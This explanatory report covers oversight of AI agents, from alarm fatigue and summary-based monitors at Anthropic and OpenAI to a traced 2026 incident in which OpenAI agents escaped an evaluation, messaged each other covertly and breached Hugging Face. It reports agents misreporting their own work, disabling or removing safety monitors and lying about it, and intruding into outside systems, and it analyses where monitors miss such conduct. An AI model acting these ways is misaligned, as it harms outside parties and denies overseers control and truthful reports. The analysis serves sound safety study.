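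Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how people respond to unreliable alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. They told students whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms would be true, then interrupted them with alarms during a demanding task. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. The 25 percent group therefore ignored most alarms, including most of the true ones.

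Suppose an operator at the bank behaves the same way, and one in 1,000 trajectories contains a serious fault. A sensitive monitor flags 90 percent of the faulty trajectories and 1 percent of the sound ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags are correct, so the operator responds to 8 percent of them and deals with about 7 percent of the faults. A stricter monitor flags 70 percent of the faulty trajectories and 0.1 percent of the sound ones. About 41 percent of its flags are correct, and the operator deals with 29 percent of the faults, about four times as many. Real operators should do better because, unlike the students, they can look for other evidence before they ignore an alarm.

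Operators at Three Mile Island were used to abnormal readings. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The crew should have been able to tell that the relief valve was open from the temperature of the pipe below it, since one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe at around that temperature for some time. When the temperature rose further during the accident, the crew dismissed the rise as leftover heat.

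### Complacency with reliable automation

Operators can also miss faults because their automation is nearly always right. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people performed three tasks from a simplified flight simulator. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch any fault the software missed. They caught far fewer of these when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

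In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later research. They concluded that *complacency*, meaning too little checking of automation that seems reliable, arises mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

Checking reliable automation less often is partly reasonable, since a person with three tasks should spend less time on the one that the software nearly always gets right. Bahodi's participants did the same when they stopped watching the map for stray robots and relied on the warnings. But when the automation misses something, the person may be out of the habit of looking.

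### More misses when targets are rare

People also overlook things that they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

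Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment but let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Later work with harder images found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem, so their effect probably depends on the task. The 30 percent figure is not a direct estimate of how much someone reading trajectories would miss.

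The rare-target effect is a reason for good filtering. If one in a million trajectories contains a serious fault, someone reading them at random will almost never find one and will soon stop expecting to. If the monitors pass on 50 cases a week and ten are real, the reviewer has good reason to look carefully. But the effect also makes it harder to check what the monitors left out, because faults are very rare among the unflagged trajectories.

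### Permission requests

Developers of AI agents have had the same problem with permission requests. Claude Code can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic wrote that users approve 93 percent of these requests, and gave this as a reason to let an automated classifier make some of the decisions.

The figure does not show how carefully users decide. If 93 percent of requests are harmless, an attentive user should approve 93 percent of them, but so might a user who clicks "yes" nearly every time and rejects the rest out of impatience. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests users approve. Harmful requests may be very rare. If a user sees 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about once every 20 working days, after approximately 999 harmless ones.

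Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This could well be a better use of their attention. However, interruptions reveal only the problems that users noticed, and the figures come from the company that sells the product.

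### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents creates a deeper problem than inattention. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people gradually lose the skills they need to supervise the agents. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this the irony of automation. A system that handles all the routine work leaves only the hardest cases to an operator who is now less practiced.

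According to Mitchell and colleagues, current agents make this worse because users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe. Users who have to approve one request after another develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They can then accept a bad plan just because the explanation is fluent.

The paper presents no new experiment and gives no approval rates, so it relies on other research. Some of that research is fairly direct evidence. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, although Passi is an author of both papers. Other evidence is less direct. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe as initial evidence. But writing an essay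 with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many faults a person catches. The evidence that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents makes them permanently worse at it. To show that their ability declines, researchers would have to test how well the same people find faults before and after months of supervision.

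Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The comparison with search engines is weak. But experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users do, which is at least compatible with adaptation and hard to explain if experience only makes people more passive.

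Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a potential feedback loop through training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such agents would make careful oversight even less likely. The paper cites related findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but it doesn't report a case in which approvals from tired operators made an agent harder to oversee.

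## What changes when a language model writes the summaries?

At CERN, an engineer can look up the rule that turns twelve states into one and work out which faults it will hide. A language model follows no such written rule when it condenses a trajectory into a paragraph. The paragraph can include a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also omit a problem, and it reads equally well either way.

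### Summaries of summaries at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. The company expected some misuse, such as spam and fraud, and also wanted to find kinds it had not thought of. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method it developed:

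1. A language model summarizes each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. These can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the summary has a few hundred. It covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses Claude.
3. The model assigns the report to a harm tier. Its instructions define the tiers and give examples, and also tell it to flag obviously harmful use that the definitions don't cover.
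4. The report cites representative interactions, so that a reviewer can check its conclusions.
5. The harm tier determines which reports go to a person, who can warn or ban the user.

Each stage of summarizing compresses the text heavily. Suppose 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each become 300 summaries of 300 tokens each, which then become one report of 1,000 tokens. The report has about three tokens, or roughly two words, for each interaction.

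Summaries can reveal things that an ordinary classifier misses. A classifier gives each interaction a score for how harmful it looks. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose a user makes 400 such requests, each scores 0.05, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The average and the maximum are both 0.05, so neither triggers the alarm. The scores don't show that the requests all concern adverts. A one-sentence summary of each request can keep that detail, and a model that reads all 400 summaries together can recognise the pattern.

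The same method could reveal the bank's £2 million loan to one borrower, but only if a model read the 40 approvals together. Anthropic usually groups interactions by user. If the bank grouped its approvals by team, each report would describe only a few ordinary loans.

The open-ended instruction in step 3 also helped the monitor flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although no instruction specifically described such attempts.

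### What 98 percent complete means

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, which included real use and attempts by staff to misuse the system. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to determine whether there was harm, and 98 percent complete enough to do so.

Whether this is reassuring depends on which interactions make up the other 2 percent. If omissions are random, a click farm with 400 requests loses about eight of them and remains just as obvious. But if 50 out of 10,000 interactions are unusual, the model might leave out the important part of every one because its instructions mention nothing similar. If it also writes 150 incomplete summaries of ordinary interactions, 98 percent of all summaries are complete, but none of the summaries of unusual interactions are. A random sample of 500 summaries would include only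 two or three of the unusual interactions, so raters could easily miss the pattern. Anthropic's raters used a diversified sample that included deliberate misuse, which reduces this risk for the kinds of misuse that staff thought to try.

Sumers and colleagues found the second level harder to evaluate, because a report on hundreds of interactions draws more abstract conclusions. Reviewers read the report and, if they agreed that it indicated a likely violation, then read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The researchers found the reports highly reliable. They also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' judgments.

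This procedure is good at detecting false accusations but much weaker at detecting omissions, because the reviewer had no reason to open the prompts if a report left out the harm. Finding such cases would require random checks of users whom nobody suspected.

### Later versions of the method

In 2025, Anthropic was extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was also working on automated measures of summary quality. It is unclear how much of the company's monitoring still works this way.

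*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a level to the method and uses it to study how agents change during training. A model shortens each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condenses the 36 summaries from each training batch into one 10,000-token summary. A model then reads all 50 batch summaries in order and proposes hypotheses about how the agents' behaviour has changed.

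The batch level could help an operator notice slow changes. If the bank kept a summary for each week, a model could compare the first with the fiftieth and detect that agents had stopped asking clients for a second document. But a batch summary has, on average, only about 280 tokens per trajectory, so it can easily omit a change that affects one agent in 36.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

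According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor the agents that its employees use for programming. The monitor reads the complete record of each session, including every message, every tool call with its output, and the agent's *chain of thought* (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts). It checks whether the agent did what the user intended and followed OpenAI's security rules.

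The monitor assigns each interaction a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of its end. In about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system. No conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as *scheming*, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own.

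If the total was 20 million, one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. But OpenAI describes some misbehaviour as "common", meaning that it affects less than 1 percent of traffic. If one such behaviour occurred in just 0.1 percent of trajectories, there would be 20,000 cases, 20 times the number of moderate alerts. The severity rating therefore probably filters out far more misbehaviour than reviewers see. This is sensible if the rating is accurate, but it makes the rating as important as the detection.

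Two of the common behaviours are forms of masking by reporting. In one, the agent tells the user something untrue about which tools it used, what they returned or whether it finished the task. In the other, the agent expresses doubts in its reasoning but omits them from its answer. The monitor can catch both because it reads the whole record, while the user may see only the answer.

OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently quantify how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. However, employees tend to report conspicuous incidents. Even for these, if employees had reported 30 and the monitor had flagged them all, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent (by the usual 95 percent confidence limit).

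OpenAI also ran a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code covertly. The monitor performed perfectly, but the company acknowledged that the test was unrealistically easy in many ways. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic is outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be thousands of trajectories.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

In July 2026, OpenAI announced another monitor for a model that can work on a problem for days or weeks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees using the model saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

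Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. The company found that during a long run, steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

Suppose one of the bank's agents is allowed to correct typing errors in an application, request a new credit score after a correction, and approve any client whose score is high enough. The agent raises a client's stated income slightly, requests a new score, and repeats this until the client passes. A monitor that checks one action at a time would miss the falsification, because each action looks permitted on its own and the pattern is visible only in the sequence.

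OpenAI's earlier monitor read complete sessions, but only after they had ended, which may be too late if a run lasts a week. The new monitor follows each session as it runs and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and staff judged all the misses to be low-severity. The company restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before the announcement.

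The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because the safeguards were a response to the incidents it replayed. The model also did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so part of the improvement could be due to chance. The label "low-severity" is debatable too. In one case the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it could take effect. An operator would probably still want to know about the attempt.

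A model can read only a limited amount at once, so a monitor may need summaries of the earlier steps in a long trajectory to judge the later ones. In the bank example, the summary "corrected errors in the application" would omit that the income went up every time.

### Agents' reports on their own work

The agent that did the work often writes the first summary. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. They planted defects in the files and checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

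| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread without saying so | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left files unread in 68 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. The agents that admitted to a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

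The researchers also ran an experiment that required some agents to delegate work to subagents and barred others from doing so. Agents that delegated covered every file more often. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. Among Claude models, incomplete reviews were more often misleading with delegation than without it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

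These percentages may not apply to other work. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A language model classified the reports, but the list of unread files came directly from the tool calls.

Records of real programming work suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. About 23 percent of these episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of episodes fell. The study could count only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so it would miss any false report that a developer believed.

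For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained, and compared them with the record of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports.

They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69 percent overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests really had passed, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which a dashboard of test results would not have shown. Dealing with a false claim took an average of four further user turns and 13 minutes of the agent's time.

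Agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building or improving other agents. Nine of the final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. A summarizer that relies on such reports will tend to report admitted failures correctly but repeat false claims of success.

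### Checking a report against the record

A second model can check the claims, but its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record and asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It found 60 percent of them. When they gave the same model a list of typical discrepancies and had it compare each claim with the record, it found 87 percent, with fewer false alarms.

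Part of the improvement may come from teaching the model the researchers' own standards, since the same team compiled the list and labelled the reports. Even so, the result suggests that if operators add a monitor with a one-line instruction, it could miss two in five false claims while appearing to check everything.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a stricter way to write summaries. A model first divides the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For each requirement at each step, the software then records three yes-or-no values:

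- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or inputs support this
- whether anything returned by a tool supports it

Each of the three values is "yes" or "no", which gives eight possible combinations, and every "yes" must point to a specific place in the record. If one of the bank's agents goes on to approve a loan but nothing in the record shows that the credit history is current, the first value is "yes" and the other two are "no". The software labels this a mismatch, and the written explanation must mention it.

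Human and automated evaluators both judged explanations produced this way to be more faithful and more complete than those from a model that was only given the record and asked to explain it. However, the method does not test whether the agent's conclusions are true. It treats a requirement as adequately supported even when the only evidence is the agent's own notes, so an agent that wrote "credit history is current" without checking would cause no mismatch. The outdated records from the bank's credit-history tool could also pass.

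### When the summarizer makes the same mistakes

The bank's monitor may run on the same model as its agents and so share some of their misreadings. Suppose agents misread 1 percent of income statements, and a monitor that reads the same statements overlooks 10 percent of these errors. One decision in 1,000 then contains an error that nobody catches. If the monitor instead shares half of the agents' misreadings and overlooks 10 percent of the rest, uncaught errors rise to 5.5 per 1,000 decisions, but the status summary looks the same.

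*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tests agents that have to judge what their teammates know or intend. Copies of one model failed together far more often than if their errors had been independent. Some of this was because certain cases were hard for every model. The rest was specific to the model and tended to be larger in more accurate models. The smaller models Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no model-specific excess, while for Claude Opus 5.5 it was a factor of 1.66. Combining different models removed this excess, but they still failed together on the cases that were hard for all of them.

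*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models share more errors, and that the difficulty of the questions explains little of this trend. The paper warns that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to detect, while the models are also becoming more alike.

These findings apply more to a summary's judgments than to its account of what the agent did. A monitor judging whether a loan is sound has to repeat much of the agent's reasoning and may make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues found with their model judges. Checking whether the agent opened a file only requires finding the tool call, which ordinary software can do.

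A monitor can also make mistakes by relying on the agent's own claims. The record includes the agent's confident closing message, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges relied on such wording. They also mention a model that learned in training to add assurances of success to its output, which raised the scores a judge gave it but not its accuracy. Using a different model as the monitor would not necessarily prevent this, because confident wording might influence that model too.

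### What people do with the summary

The final reader is a person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in the record of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists its steps and summarizes groups of them. They found it long-winded, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts at set tasks ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated the price. Only three of the participants noticed.

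The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of what the agent had done, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

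The researchers then built a display around the checklist, with each item linked to the relevant steps, and compared it with the normal display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, two correct and two wrong.

| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
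| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

On average, people were slightly faster and more confident with the new display, but not meaningfully more accurate. They made 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. With either display, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

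With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals for overall accuracy, time and confidence all include zero. The interval for the last row barely excludes zero, so the best-supported effect of the new display is that people felt surer when they accepted a wrong answer.

One possible reason is that the checklist followed the agent's account. The researchers prepared it by hand, and if the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, they gave it a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. Participants could open the steps behind each mark, but they often checked easily verified parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

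## What happened to the warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI staff had noticed some of the behaviour behind the breach about six weeks before it happened. The company has since published dates, and sometimes times, for this and later warnings, so we can trace how far each one went.

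### Six warnings

The agents were meant to work separately, and many were not allowed to use the internet. They could download software packages from a shared internal service called Artifactory. From May, agents also used Artifactory to leave each other messages.

The table is based on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

| Date | Who saw what | How they interpreted it | Where it stopped |
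|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not report this | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network, and on-call staff investigated | Agents taking ExploitGym were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
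| 4–6 July | Artifactory broke down, and responders found signs of a takeover | A security flaw in Artifactory | Responders repaired Artifactory, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected that data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | Unexpected behaviour in ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
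| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | Both companies were probably investigating the same attack | It did not stop: OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

Even the observation in late May came some time after the behaviour began. An agent had written an unexpected file to Artifactory on 20 April, and the first message dates from 12 May.

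Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and received about 1,300 transcripts. However, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. None of the six warnings falls in that week. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive also cites reports that the company restricted independent auditing of the failures.

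Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's account includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. We therefore know roughly when each warning arrived but very little about why people responded as they did.

### The decision to let the run continue

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. The responders worked out which evaluation the agents belonged to, found the message board and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to get into the network, but they let the run continue. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the alert, and they kept using it until the service broke down on 4 July.

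Agents in the ExploitGym test have to attack software, so staff may have seen an alert about hacking as normal, much as operators expect low pressure while a plant is starting up. But the agents were supposed to attack the software in their tasks, not the network around it.

To judge the decision fairly, without hindsight, we would need to know how many similar alerts the staff received and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published these figures. Even if most were harmless, that would excuse the decision less than usual, because the staff had already confirmed that agents meant to be isolated were communicating.

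OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have" instead.

### A repair that cleared the message board

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to a takeover with administrator rights. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

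The responders repaired Artifactory quickly and fairly thoroughly. They preserved the old storage and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. But the rebuild also cleared the message board from the running system. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

In dependability engineering terms, the outage was a failure caused by more than one fault. The responders fixed the flaw in Artifactory, but the agents' tendency to look for ways around restrictions remained, as did the tasks that encouraged it. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one of them had a reason to look for another route when one was closed.

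On-call staff identified the message board eight days before the repair began, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at the time that it existed or understand its significance. If they had known, they might have asked, before letting the evaluations resume, why isolated agents were communicating.

### The last five days

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents. According to Forlini, the company learned about the breach only a week after it happened.

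The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A slow response can therefore put monitoring tools at risk.

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its own investigation. Once the two companies compared their findings, the connection was fairly clear.

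### Three different causes

More monitoring would have helped with only some of these problems, because the warnings failed for three different reasons.

OpenAI already used language models to monitor many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach. This was a gap in coverage rather than fault masking, because no monitor had produced a finding for a higher level to leave out. However, an unmonitored evaluation looks the same on a list of alarms as one that is going well. It is unclear whether the monitors covered the training runs in which the message board first appeared in May. If they did, either they failed to detect it or someone set their warnings aside.

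The response to the outage resembles masking by recovery. Responders knew the outage was a security problem and not just a crash, but they treated it as an infrastructure fault and repaired Artifactory without correcting the agents' behaviour. Once the service was working again, its status no longer gave anyone a reason to look at the agents.

Information failed to reach the leaders in a way that resembles masking by reporting, except that people, rather than an aggregation rule, condensed it. On 27 June, the responders had a detailed and worrying explanation of the alert, but they reduced it to the judgment that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which suggests that the earlier rules left much to individual judgment.

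### Would the current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads the agents' reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents does.

The published times make the claim plausible. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They had reached the internet more than three days earlier and set up the new message board about two and a half days earlier, so an alert about either event would have come in time. They found the Hugging Face credentials only 19 hours before the breach, so an alert about that would have come too late for the claim to hold. OpenAI does not say which event would have triggered the alert.

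However, the test behind the claim has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's misbehaviour. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved, and the current system may include these improvements. A fairer test would use the monitor as it was in early July, or try the current one on incidents its developers had not studied. OpenAI would also have to report false alarms, because a monitor that paged staff about every evaluation would also have caught this incident.

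Another safeguard, OpenAI's auto-review mode, provides somewhat better evidence. In this mode, a model checks an agent's riskier tool calls before the agent carries them out. OpenAI already offered the mode to customers and does not mention adapting it to the incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

Paging staff promptly would not have been enough by itself. On 27 June, staff received a correct alert and found the right explanation for it, but let the run continue.

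### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its more capable Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

Alerts go to both security staff and researchers. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page.

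The new rule requires staff to pause the run after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false, whereas in June the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. The responders of 27 June could not have shown that the alert was false, because it was real, but the rule would have required a pause only if the alert had counted as severe.

The other major change is that OpenAI is specifying which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The triggers include agents trying to get around a boundary or communicating without permission, so the message board should now trigger escalation. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

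Employees can now also report something they notice outside the alarm system. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's new internal reporting process, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that any employee can flag a suspected incident for review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer.

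OpenAI was slow to disclose the six incidents, including the message board. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered several of them on 25 May. It published them on 16 September, nearly four months later.

### How the rules worked in September and October

On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The incident is better evidence of fast detection than the replay of the July breach because it happened during live training.

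But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit applied and began when the person started the review, the pause should have come about 48 minutes after the agent contacted the chatbot. It is unclear whether the alert was severe enough to trigger the limit. The delay matters because, in July, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI revised its response procedures again.

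The company also found similar cases that the monitor had rated less severe than expected. In some of them, the agent had sent requests to the outside service but failed to get the information it was looking for, and the alert was taken to mean that it had not reached the service. This is masking by reporting again, since the monitor had recorded the event but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong.

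The 30-minute rule could give engineers a further reason to rate fewer alerts as severe, since doing so reduces how often an alert that staff cannot settle in time interrupts someone's research. There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, but the rule makes it important to check lower-rated alerts.

Monitoring also still had gaps. On 3 October, an agent switched off alerts meant for the security team because it decided that its instructions not to send messages on the company's workplace chat also covered safety notifications. On 6 October, another agent removed its monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

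The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI did not place the two October incidents in its most severe category. The company said it was making monitoring harder to disable and testing whether its models tend to avoid it. Without such protection, requiring monitoring at the start of a run does not ensure that the monitor is still working at the end.

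### The Medicare portal

In a separate case, the Australian Prime Minister's office learned of an agent's intrusion 92 days after it happened. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

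The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages, show where the time went:

- OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days.
- The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days later.

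The email was an urgent warning, but it went to an inbox for routine security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed it until a daily check almost 36 hours later, and staff began to verify the flaw only after the weekend.

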